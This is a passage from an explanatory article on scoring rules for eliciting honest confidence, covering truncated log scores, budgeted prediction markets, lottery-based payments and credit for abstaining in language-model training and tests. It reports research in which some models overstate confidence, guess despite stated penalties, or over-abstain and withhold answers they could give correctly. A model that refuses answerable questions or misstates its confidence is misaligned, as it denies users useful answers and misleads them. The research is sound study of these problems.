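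For the log score, the equivalent fix is to count any report above 99% as 99% and any below 1% as 1%. The lowest score is then ln 0.01 and the highest is ln 0.99. Adding 4.61 to every score gives a one-sided reward under which honest reports have the highest expected reward for all beliefs between 1% and 99%. Reports of 99% and 100% earn the same reward, so a developer can only read either as "at least 99%".

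A wider range extends the incentive for honesty to very small chances of error, but it weakens incentives in the middle of the scale because the total incentive is fixed. If a developer rescales this limited log score to run from 0 to 1, its curvature is about 22 at a belief of 0.99 and about 0.87 at 0.5, where it is less than half that of the Brier rule. Moving the limits out to 0.1% and 99.9% reduces the curvature at 0.5 to about 0.58.

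### Truncated log scoring in the classroom

Psychologists met this problem in the 1960s, when they tried to get more information out of multiple-choice tests. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966) looked for strictly proper scoring rules for such tests and called strict properness the "reproducing property". Later researchers took the truncated logarithmic score, a log score with a capped penalty, from their work.

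In *A computer program for administering and scoring confidence tests*, Rippey (1986) credits Shuford and colleagues with finding that the truncated score has the reproducing property for probabilities between 0.027 and 0.973. These are the limits calculated above for a log score with a floor at 0.01.

Rippey's own formula for a question with three options is 50 log₁₀(3P) + 76, where P is the probability the student gave to the correct answer. Because P must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the score runs from about 0 to just under 100, so in practice it is a one-sided reward. A student who gives each option a probability of one third gets 76.

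He considers the deviation from honesty negligible, which seems right for his purpose. His students could choose only multiples of 10%. On a question with two options, a student deciding between 90% and 100% should pick 100% once their belief is above about 96%. On that scale, students couldn't have reported the difference between 97% and 99% even if they had wanted to. A developer has more reason to worry if the model can state any percentage and such small differences matter.

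In *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) used the truncated log score and wrote, without mentioning the exception, that students maximize their expected score only by giving honest probabilities. One of their experiments could hardly have revealed the problem. They gave students fact sheets that ruled out one, two, three or four of five possible answers to questions on obscure subjects. A student who used the sheet properly, and knew nothing else, would believe each remaining answer had a probability of 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, and each excluded answer a probability of 0. None of these probabilities lies in the narrow bands just above 0 and just below 1 where the floor rewards exaggeration.

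Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, instead limited the probabilities students could report. Students had to give every answer a probability of at least 0.01, so with two answers they could give neither more than 0.99. Shuford and Brown accept that this makes very small probabilities less accurate, and suggest a much lower limit where those matter. On their scale, scores for two answers run from about −85 to 15, and each tenfold reduction in the limit adds 50 points to the largest penalty. A student who knows nothing about the two answers but gives one of them 0.99 loses 35 points on average.

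A computer program can easily break the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. With three answers and a minimum of 0.01 each, the most a student can give to one answer is 0.98. But if a program accepts a report of 100%, 0% and 0% and then adjusts each number separately, it scores the report as 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 1.01. That report never scores worse than the permitted one, and it scores better if the favoured answer is right, so claiming certainty again earns a small bonus. This problem doesn't arise when a model states a single confidence, as long as the program uses the same limited number whether the answer is right or wrong.

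A "clipped" reward could have either a floor on the score or a limit on the confidence. Tan and colleagues, for instance, describe the reward in *Rewarding Doubt* as a clipped log loss, which fits both methods. With a cutoff of 1% at each end, a right answer stated at 100% earns ln 1 = 0 if the score has a floor and ln 0.99 = −0.01 if the confidence is limited. Because of that difference, a model with belief 0.98 should report 100% under the first method and 98% under the second.

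Forecasting sites use a third method, mixing every forecast with a little uncertainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that for questions with a numerical answer, where a forecast is a curve over the possible values, the site adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every curve to prevent extreme log scores. Because the site changes the report before scoring it, a more extreme report can't increase the possible gain without also increasing the possible loss. But the mixed forecast is now the one that should match the forecaster's belief.

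A similar adjustment for a single confidence c would replace it with 0.01 + 0.98c. A model with belief 0.9 would then do best by stating 90.8%, which the formula turns into 90%. A developer who uses this method should show users the adjusted number, since the model has a small incentive to overstate its confidence.

None of these repairs helps if a second cutoff applies to the total score. Shuford and Brown warn that students must be trying to maximize their expected score, not their chance of passing or of beating their classmates. Suppose a student needs 10 more points from the last question to pass, and thinks one of its two answers is 60% likely. An honest report can earn at most about 4 points, so the student is sure to fail. Reporting 80% earns just over 10 points if the answer is right, which gives a 60% chance of passing. A student who is already 10 points above the pass mark should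 report no more than about 68%, even when 90% sure, because a wrong answer at that level still leaves a pass.

### When a participant can't risk more than it holds

A limit on losses can also restrict which reports a participant may make. Prediction markets are the standard example. In economist Robin Hanson's *market scoring rule*, the market has a current probability for an event, and any trader may change it. When the outcome is known, the trader receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. A trader who cares only about average profit, and can afford any loss, does best by moving the market's probability all the way to the one they believe.

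Fortnow and Sami (2012), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, study traders with limited budgets. A trade requires a budget equal to the most the trader could lose on it. Most traders face a limit, because many real-money markets cap how much each person can invest and play-money markets restrict how many points people can obtain.

Suppose a market uses the log score and starts at 0.5. A trader with belief 0.9 would like to move it to 0.9, which gains ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59, if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the trader loses ln(0.5/0.1), about 1.61. A trader who holds only 0.3 has to stop at the probability c where

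ln(0.5/(1 − c)) = 0.3.

This gives c = 1 − 0.5e^(−0.3), or about 0.63. The expected profit falls from about 0.37 to 0.18, but the trader can't do better without risking money they don't have.

The result is very different if the trader can take the same bet but walk away from any loss above 0.3. A trader who moves the market to 1 then gains ln 2, about 0.69, if the event happens and loses 0.3 if it doesn't. Even a trader who has no new information and agrees with the market's 50% estimate expects to make about 0.20. The table compares the two limits.

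| Trader's belief | No limit on losses | May not risk more than 0.3 | Losses above 0.3 forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 1 |

Forecasters overstate their confidence when their losses are forgiven and understate it when they have a hard budget. The understated report is easier to use. An observer who sees this trader stop at 0.63 can conclude that the trader's belief is at least 0.63, while a report of 1 from someone with forgiven losses shows only which side they favour.

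A hard budget also limits the report at both ends. In this market, a trader with 0.3 can report anything between about 0.37 and 0.63. With 3.91, the range is 0.01 to 0.99, the same limits that fix the log score. If losses above 3.91 were forgiven instead, the trader would report honestly only when their belief was between 0.027 and 0.973, as with the floored log score.

When a trader has too little money to move the market all the way to their belief, later traders can move it further. If every trader believes the probability is 0.9 and has 0.3 to bet, the second moves the market from 0.63 to about 0.73, and the sixth reaches 0.9. None of them pushes it past their belief. When a model reports its confidence once under a fixed limit, no later trader can move the report closer to the model's belief.

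With three or more outcomes, a budget can distort the direction of a trade as well as its size. In a market with three candidates at one third each, a trader with a budget of 0.3 can't push any candidate below about 24.7%. If the trader believes the candidates' chances are 80%, 15% and 5%, the most profitable trade sets the market to 50.6%, 24.7% and 24.7%. This hides the trader's view that the second candidate is three times as likely to win as the third. Someone who believed 80%, 5% and 15% would make the same trade.

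Fortnow and Sami prove that when losses are capped and there are three or more outcomes, every smooth scoring rule of the usual kind leaves some traders whose best move isn't straight towards their belief, and whole regions of beliefs that lead to the same report. They prove a similar result for two yes-or-no events that everyone knows to be independent, such as hurricane strikes in different years.

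In their alternative, each trader states a budget as well as a belief, and deposits the budget in advance so nobody can exaggerate it. The mechanism moves the market to a weighted average of the old forecast and the stated belief. Traders do best by reporting both numbers honestly, and they can't profit by splitting a trade between several accounts. Because later participants know the budget, they can infer the trader's belief from the size of the move.

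## Can a single fixed prize elicit a probability?

A single fixed prize can elicit an exact probability if chance partly determines whether it is awarded. The scheme computes a score from the stated confidence and the outcome, then awards the prize with a probability equal to that score. This lets a pass/fail signal replace a graded one. Economists developed the method for people who dislike risk, but experiments have given mixed results on how well people respond to it.

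### Turning a score into a chance

Any proper rule with scores between 0 and 1 can set the chance of winning the prize. Under the Brier rule, a model that states 70% wins with probability 0.91 if its answer is right and 0.51 if it is wrong. If the prize is worth 1, the expected reward is still p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c), so honest reporting is still best. This holds only if the draw doesn't depend on how other answers did, unlike in a contest with one winner.

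The scheme is one-sided, but it sometimes awards the prize for a wrong answer, so it isn't a success-only reward. This means a grader that never passes a wrong answer can't run it.

Economists call this the *binarised scoring rule*. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, pay the prize when the forecast's error is smaller than a random number. A right answer stated at 70% has a squared error of 0.09, so it wins the prize 91% of the time if the number is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, use an equivalent version without squares, in which a computer draws two random numbers. If the event happens, participants win when their report is above the smaller number. If it doesn't, they win when their report is below the larger one.

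### A random threshold

Another method compares the stated confidence with a random threshold t, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If c is at least t, the model wins the prize when its answer is right. If c is below t, the model wins with probability t, whether its answer is right or wrong. The overall chance of winning is

pc + (1 − c²)/2.

The first term covers thresholds up to c, which come up with probability c and give the model a chance p of winning. The second term adds up the chance of winning, t, over all thresholds t between c and 1. As c rises, the total changes at the rate p − c, which is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p. The total is therefore highest at c = p, where the chance of winning is (1 + p²)/2.

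At each threshold t, the program chooses between a bet on the answer, which wins with probability p, and a lottery, which wins with probability t. It picks the bet if the model's stated confidence is above t, and the lottery otherwise. If a model with belief 0.7 states 90%, it gets the bet for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where the lottery's chance of winning would have been 0.1 higher on average. The threshold falls in that range a fifth of the time, so exaggerating lowers the model's overall chance of winning by 0.02.

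Averaged over thresholds, the reward is 1 − (1 − c)²/2 for a right answer and (1 − c²)/2 for a wrong one. This equals the rescaled sum of the Brier and right-or-wrong rewards, so the random threshold also satisfies the best-effort condition. A deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% wins half the time, whereas it always wins under the Brier lottery. The drawback is that misreporting confidence lowers the expected reward by only half as much as under the Brier lottery.

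The threshold doesn't have to be evenly distributed. Healy shows that other distributions also produce proper rules. The curvature at any confidence is the density of thresholds there. Drawing thresholds evenly between 80% and 100% gives a curvature of 5 in that range, close to the 5.6 that the payment limits allow.

### Why economists pay in chances

A Brier payment in cash can lead a risk-averse expert to report 50%. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) prove more generally, in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, that under a broad class of proper rules for two outcomes, risk-averse people shade their reports towards 50%, and that the shading increases with risk aversion.

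For the log score, an exact formula gives the probability a person will report under exponential utility, a common model of risk aversion. If the person's risk aversion multiplied by the size of the stakes is 1, they report 75% when they believe 90%, and about 91% when they believe 99%. Cutting the stakes to a tenth raises the first report to about 88%. Smaller payments therefore reduce the distortion, but they also give people less reason to think carefully.

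An offset can also change what such people report. If someone becomes less risk-averse as they get richer, a larger offset brings their report closer to their belief.

Paying in chances to win a single prize removes the problem for anyone who maximises expected utility. The only outcomes are winning and not winning, so expected utility rises in a straight line with the chance of winning. Cautious and risk-seeking people therefore both do best by maximising that chance, which they do by reporting honestly.

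Liu and Saona describe a 2011 result by the economist Nicolas Lambert on schemes that must work for people with widely varying attitudes to risk. If such a scheme sets a fixed cash payment for each combination of report and outcome, it can generally elicit only whether an event is more likely than not. Choosing at random between fixed prizes makes it possible to elicit the exact probability.

Liu and Saona's own paper, from November 2026, finds a similar limit for exponential utility. They look for cash rules that stay proper at every degree of risk aversion. Only two kinds exist, apart from some freedom at reports of exactly 0% and 100%. In one, the payment doesn't depend on the report. The other pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome reported as more likely happens and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't.

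An employer who knows exactly how risk-averse the expert is can do better by designing a proper rule in units of utility and converting it to cash. For moderate risk aversion, the converted Brier rule makes the safe report of 50% less tempting by paying about 68 out of 100 for it, instead of 75.

Liu and Saona also ask which bounded rule gives a risk-averse expert the most reason to do research. The best rule resembles a V-shaped one with its corner at the expert's initial belief. In their example, the expert starts at 50%, and research would move the belief to 25% or 75%. Under a simple two-payment rule of this kind with a maximum payment of 1, an expert who doesn't mind risk would pay up to 0.25 for the research. A moderately risk-averse expert would pay slightly more, 0.263, because the research also makes the payment less uncertain. As risk aversion grows without limit, the amount falls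 to zero.

### What people do with the lottery

The lottery did better in the first experiments. The published version of Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013) reports that the lottery brought predictions closer to the true probability than the cash Brier rule did. *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) found the same when each participant faced only one of the two rules.

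People can still misreport a lot under a rule that does better than the cash rule. Danz and colleagues tested this by showing students a probability and asking them to report it, with about 60 students in each version of the experiment. For example, students saw that a computer would select a red urn with a 3-in-10 chance, then used a slider to state how likely red was. The prize was $8. Every version included the statement that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, but the versions differed in what else they explained. The researchers counted any report other than the given probability as false.

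| What students saw about the lottery | False reports, all questions | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% | Of which moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description of the procedure, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Neither procedure nor numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

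The last two columns both show shares of all reports on those questions. Showing students the incentives nearly doubled the overall rate of false reports. The average false report in the first group was off by about 17 percentage points, which is too much to be a small slip of the slider. In another version, students learned their chances of winning only after each round, and false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

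A likely cause of these false reports is that a report nearer 50% seems to protect students against the less likely colour while barely lowering their overall chance of winning. Someone who sees an 80% chance of red and reports 70% raises their chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers their overall chance by only one percentage point. The calculator removed the tendency to err towards 50%, which suggests that some students had trouble combining the two chances. Risk aversion doesn't explain the false reports, because in theory the lottery removes its effect, and students' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who made them.

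Danz and colleagues then removed the forecasting task and asked 162 people to choose directly from the 11 pairs of chances behind the rule. Most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a more balanced pair than the best one.

Such distortions can change a study's conclusions. The researchers repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition with 142 participants. When they hid the numerical incentives, men rated their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance. The gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant when they showed the incentives.

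Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original laboratory data in a *Replication Report* and confirmed the bias towards 50%. New experiments have given that finding less support. In *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, Healy and Kagel gave 122 students the binarised rule, 122 a random-threshold scheme and 63 no details of the incentives. The students answered both alone and in pairs that had to agree on a number by chat, so the researchers could read their reasons.

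When 12 of 20 marbles were red, only 3.4% of individuals under the binarised rule failed to report 60%, against 7.9% of those who saw no details. On a coin flip, the error rate was higher under the binarised rule, at 15.2% against 6.3%. Both true answers are at or near 50%, where Danz and colleagues also found the fewest false reports, so these questions are a weak test of whether reports are pulled towards 50%. The chats are more informative, and they show that 8 of 61 pairs under the binarised rule gave at least one answer that differed from a belief they had stated, compared with 3 of 61 under the threshold scheme. Most errors came from confusion about hard questions.

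Healy and Kagel had students type numbers instead of using a slider, and their version of the binarised rule had half the usual incentive. They don't describe their results as a failed replication. After a further online test with about 100 adults per version, they concluded that the results are sensitive to the interface.

They recommend the threshold scheme, presented as a list. Each row offers a choice, such as $8 if the event happens or $8 with a 40% chance, and the computer picks one row to pay. A participant only has to prefer the better option on each row, as Healy explains in *Explaining the BDM*. The binarised rule also requires them to combine their own belief with the lottery's odds. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* (Hao and Houser, 2012) compared two forms of the random-threshold method. According to Healy and Kagel's summary, a rising clock worked better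 than asking for a number directly.

Healy and Kagel tested a lottery version of the rule in the snow-forecast example, under which anyone with a belief above 50% should report 100%. Their most surprising result was that 89.8% of individuals and every pair still reported 60% on the marble question. People may dislike lying, or may not study the payments closely. In either case, honest reports under a proper rule don't show that the rule caused the honesty. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, which also found that complex incentives don't always give better data than simply asking.

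### What carries over to models

Standard reinforcement learning pushes a model towards higher expected reward, so uneven rewards give it no reason to shift its stated confidence towards 50%. A model in training also doesn't process a table of chances unless a developer puts one in the prompt. If the training program accepts fractional rewards, it can use f(c) and g(c) directly, and a lottery with the same average rewards only adds noise.

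That noise makes the advantage of an honest report harder to detect. At belief 0.7, detecting the advantage of reporting 70% over 60% took about 340 answers under the ordinary Brier reward. With a Brier lottery, it takes about 3,500 even if the program uses the same random number to score both reports, and about 12,200 if it uses separate random numbers.

A lottery is more useful when training can only keep or discard each answer. The developer can keep each answer with a probability equal to its score, then train the model to imitate the answers that remain. Suppose a model believes each answer has a 70% chance of being correct, but states 60%, 70% and 100% equally often. A lottery based on the Brier score would keep 78%, 79% and 70% of these answers. If each round of training exactly reproduced the mix that the lottery kept, reports of 70% would become twice as common as reports of 100%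 after about six rounds, but twice as common as reports of 60% only after about 54.

This filter also keeps many wrong answers, which the model then learns to imitate. Of the wrong answers stated at 70%, the Brier lottery keeps 51% and the random threshold keeps 25.5%. The random threshold is therefore better if the developer also wants correct answers, though it gives the model a weaker incentive to state an exact number.

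For people, Danz and colleagues suggest asking a coarser question with a stronger incentive, such as whether a belief is above a cutoff. The same approach could help with models. If users need to know only whether an answer is at least 90% likely to be right, the developer can fix the threshold at 0.9 and let the model choose between a bet on its answer and a 90% chance of the prize. A model with belief 0.8 that wrongly claims to be above the cutoff lowers its expected chance of winning by 0.1. Under the evenly drawn threshold, stating 90% instead of 80% would lower it by only 0.005.

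## How much credit should "I don't know" earn?

"I don't know" should earn the average reward for answering at the lowest confidence at which the developer wants an answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the developer wants answers only when they are at least 75% likely to be right, abstaining should earn 0.75. On a fixed set of questions, this credit leads to the same choices as a penalty for errors, so a reward that never goes below zero can still discourage guessing.

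### Penalty or credit

The traditional way to discourage guessing is to take off points for errors. In the version that Kalai and colleagues analyse, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with belief p that answers has an expected reward of

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is above t, so a model with a lower belief does better by abstaining.

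A credit for abstaining can replace the penalty. Multiplying every score by 1 − t and then adding t gives 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering now earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the model should still answer only when p is above t. The table shows both versions for t = 0.75.

| Scheme | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Answering at belief 0.6 | Answering at belief 0.8 |
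|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Credit | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Under both schemes, the model should abstain at belief 0.6 and answer at belief 0.8. Wrong answers earn nothing under the credit scheme, as they do under a success-only reward, but the model gives up a guaranteed 0.75 whenever it answers, so a wrong guess leaves it worse off than abstaining.

OpenAI's suggested instructions in 2025 used the penalty. Kalai and colleagues mostly use the credit because they consider its incentives easier to understand. The choice doesn't affect algorithms such as GRPO, which rescale the rewards for each question and so give each response the same weight under either scheme. A developer who can only keep or discard responses can apply the credit by keeping every right answer, discarding every wrong one and keeping a random 75% of the abstentions.

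The two schemes stop being equivalent if the model can add its own questions or claims, because it could then earn 0.75 for each one it declines.

*Knowing When to Quit*, a 2026 paper on models that can stop partway through their reasoning, gives this credit as a fixed reward between 0 and 1 for stopping. The developer adjusts the reward to control how often the model gives up.

### Too little credit and too much

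The right threshold depends on how much an error harms the user. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, compared with no answer, t should be 0.75. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, so no single threshold suits every question.

The next table shows the effects of different credits when a model's beliefs are accurate and spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The last column counts abstentions on questions the model would have answered correctly.

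| Credit for abstaining | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 21.9% | 3.1% | 75% | 28.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

If "I don't know" earns no credit, the model always guesses. Raising the credit from 0.75 to 0.9 prevents 2.6 wrong answers per 100 questions but loses 12.4 right ones, which is worthwhile only if wrong answers are very harmful.

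If "I don't know" earns a credit of 1, abstaining is at least as good as answering, however confident the model is. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) nevertheless uses this reward, giving 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty. The training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour (a *KL penalty*). With a moderate penalty, the model kept its original accuracy when it had to answer, and when it could abstain, it did so mainly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The reward alone gives the model no reason to answer, so this result depends on the strength of the penalty.

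Even with a well-chosen credit, we learn little about the model's belief from whether it answers. With t = 0.75, the model answers if its belief is 76% or 99%, and abstains if it is 74% or 1%. As with the V-shaped rule, the expected-reward curve has a single corner, here at 0.75, so the scheme rewards the model only for being on the correct side of it.

### Averaging over every threshold

A developer can recover the full belief by combining many thresholds. The model gives an answer and states a confidence c, and the program works out what would have happened at every threshold. For thresholds up to c, the program submits the answer, which earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. For thresholds above c, it abstains and collects the credit t. If all thresholds count equally, the average rewards are

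f(c) = c + (1 − c²)/2 = 1 − (1 − c)²/2

g(c) = (1 − c²)/2.

The term (1 − c²)/2 is the total credit from thresholds between c and 1. For example, an answer given at 70% confidence earns 0.955 if right and 0.255 if wrong.

These rewards equal Damani and colleagues' reward (the right-or-wrong reward minus the Brier score), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They also equal the average rewards in the random-threshold lottery. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the unscaled version by averaging over the threshold t, with rewards of 1 for right, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for wrong.

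A developer can weight the thresholds unequally. Let w(t) be the weight on threshold t, with a total weight of 1. A wrong answer then earns the integral of t · w(t) from c to 1, and a right answer earns that amount plus the total weight below c. The curvature of the expected-reward curve at any confidence equals the weight there, so the developer can choose where honesty matters most. If half the weight is on 0.5 and half on 0.9, the reward distinguishes only between beliefs below 50%, between 50% and 90%, and above 90%. The exact belief is the uniquely best report only if the developer puts some weight everywhere.

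Wu and colleagues also tried weights proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)), which are largest near 0 and 1. They removed the most extreme thresholds and limited the stated confidence to the same range. This gives a log score of that limited confidence, plus a bonus for right answers. With limits at 1% and 99%, a threshold near 99% gets about 25 times as much weight as one at 50%.

Averaging penalties gives a different reward from averaging credits, even though they lead to the same choice at each threshold. Tan and colleagues derive the penalty version, which with equal weights is f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer scores about −3.6 at 99% confidence, and the score falls without limit as confidence approaches 100%, because the penalty scheme multiplies the stakes at each threshold t by 1/(1 − t). Averaging credits keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

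Whatever the weights, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence, so the model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues also prove that, conversely, every smooth reward scheme that favours honest confidence and never favours deliberate errors is a weighted average of these answer-or-abstain schemes, plus a constant for right answers and another, no larger, for wrong ones.

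### Telling a model what an error costs

Stating the penalty in the prompt is cheaper than retraining a model, but models have responded to it unevenly. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error and could abstain. On mathematics, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages about −9 points per question, whereas always abstaining would score 0.

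In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues found a stronger response when they gave SimpleQA's factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told the models how much credit abstaining would earn (0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9), and the models abstained more as the credit rose. At a credit of 0.5, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score on the penalty scale from 0.05 to 0.18. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four models were still so overconfident that they scored below zero on that scale, worse than if they had declined every question.

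Stating a scoring rule can also make a cautious model guess. Without one, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions in the test and got 16.0% right. When told that only right answers would earn credit, it declined 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Without the rule, its accuracy was therefore lower than o4-mini's because it declined so many questions, not because it had less knowledge.

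Training a single model to follow any stated threshold has worked poorly so far. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems with a random threshold in each prompt. Its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even when the threshold was zero. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a similar-sized model with penalties drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Abstention rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

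Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated its confidence and a program applied the threshold afterwards. On 100 very hard competition problems, their model with the evenly weighted reward got 39.5% right when it had to answer everything, compared with 36.1% for a model trained on correctness alone. With a threshold of 50%, it either gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the other model.

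A single stated confidence level can serve users with different thresholds, but it may not serve each of them as well as a specialised model. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their specialised models, each trained separately, with one trained on Damani and colleagues' type of reward. The results were similar when errors carried no penalty, but the specialised models scored higher whenever they did.

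### Training with three rewards

Most experiments train a model with one fixed set of rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors. If these are 1, a and −L, the model should answer when its belief is above

(a + L)/(1 + L).

The common choice of 1, 0 and −1 therefore sets the threshold at 50%.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used those values to train two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It also trained versions with a two-way reward that treated abstentions as errors, and tested all of them on four sets of factual questions. When the larger model, Llama 3.1, could consult retrieved documents, the two-way version averaged 52.2% right and 47.7% wrong, and almost never abstained. The three-way version got 44.4% right and 18.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 37%. Per 100 questions, it therefore made about 29 fewer errors and gave about 8 fewer right answers.

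They also varied the abstention reward on one of the question sets:

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. However, their measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth 0.5, the model trained with that reward scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The experiment supports setting the reward to what an abstention is worth to the user, rather than using any one value in general.

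Small changes in the credit can have much larger effects. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of −1 for errors. The shares below come from a test set of only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite (2B): right / wrong / abstained | Qwen (4B): right / wrong / abstained |
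|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Granite got 47% right before training. If its beliefs didn't separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, they would be about 47% on every question, so it should answer everything when the threshold is below 47% and nothing when the threshold is above it. Its results come close to that pattern. Qwen's share of questions answered changed more gradually with the threshold, as expected if its beliefs vary more from question to question.

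On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, Granite never learned to abstain. It said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues then added a step before reinforcement learning, training the model to imitate "I don't know" responses on questions it had got wrong. With an abstention reward of 0, this version abstained on 96% of the mathematics problems and got 2% right, down from 46% originally.

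Mohamadi and colleagues got better results with separate penalties on MATH, a set of competition problems. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstentions from almost none to 34%. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. Its share of wrong answers was below 2%, compared with about 15% without a penalty.

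With a penalty of 20, however, the puzzle model stopped answering. It could have earned more by answering some puzzles, because the model trained with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time when it answered. Answers that reliable earn at least 0.79 points on average, even with a penalty of 20. *KARL* (2026) describes how training can get stuck in this state. Once every sampled response to a question is an abstention, they all earn the same reward and the model stops learning from that question.

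*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar failure at a lower penalty. It predicts that its model will start to abstain at a penalty of 2.34, where an answer with a 70% chance of being right breaks even. At 1.25 times that penalty, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. At four times the predicted penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved. Those problems had chances of success well above the 90% needed to justify an answer at that penalty, so the model wasn't judging each problem separately.

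*TIAR* (2026) proposes varying the credit by question. The credit is 1 if all the model's attempts fail and falls to 0 if half of them succeed. This rewards abstention most on questions the model has little hope of answering correctly, but extra wrong attempts also raise the credit for abstaining on the same question.

### How tests count errors and abstentions

Most popular tests still give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential ones, using leaderboards from June 2025, and found that only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error but ranks models mainly by accuracy. Some developers now report a score that subtracts points for errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, for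 example, uses a *net score* of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so guessing improves a model's expected score when it has more than a 50% chance of being right.

How answers are scored can affect whether a developer adopts a method that reduces errors. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and the score included it, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend stating the scoring rule in each question, but acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold in ordinary prompts.

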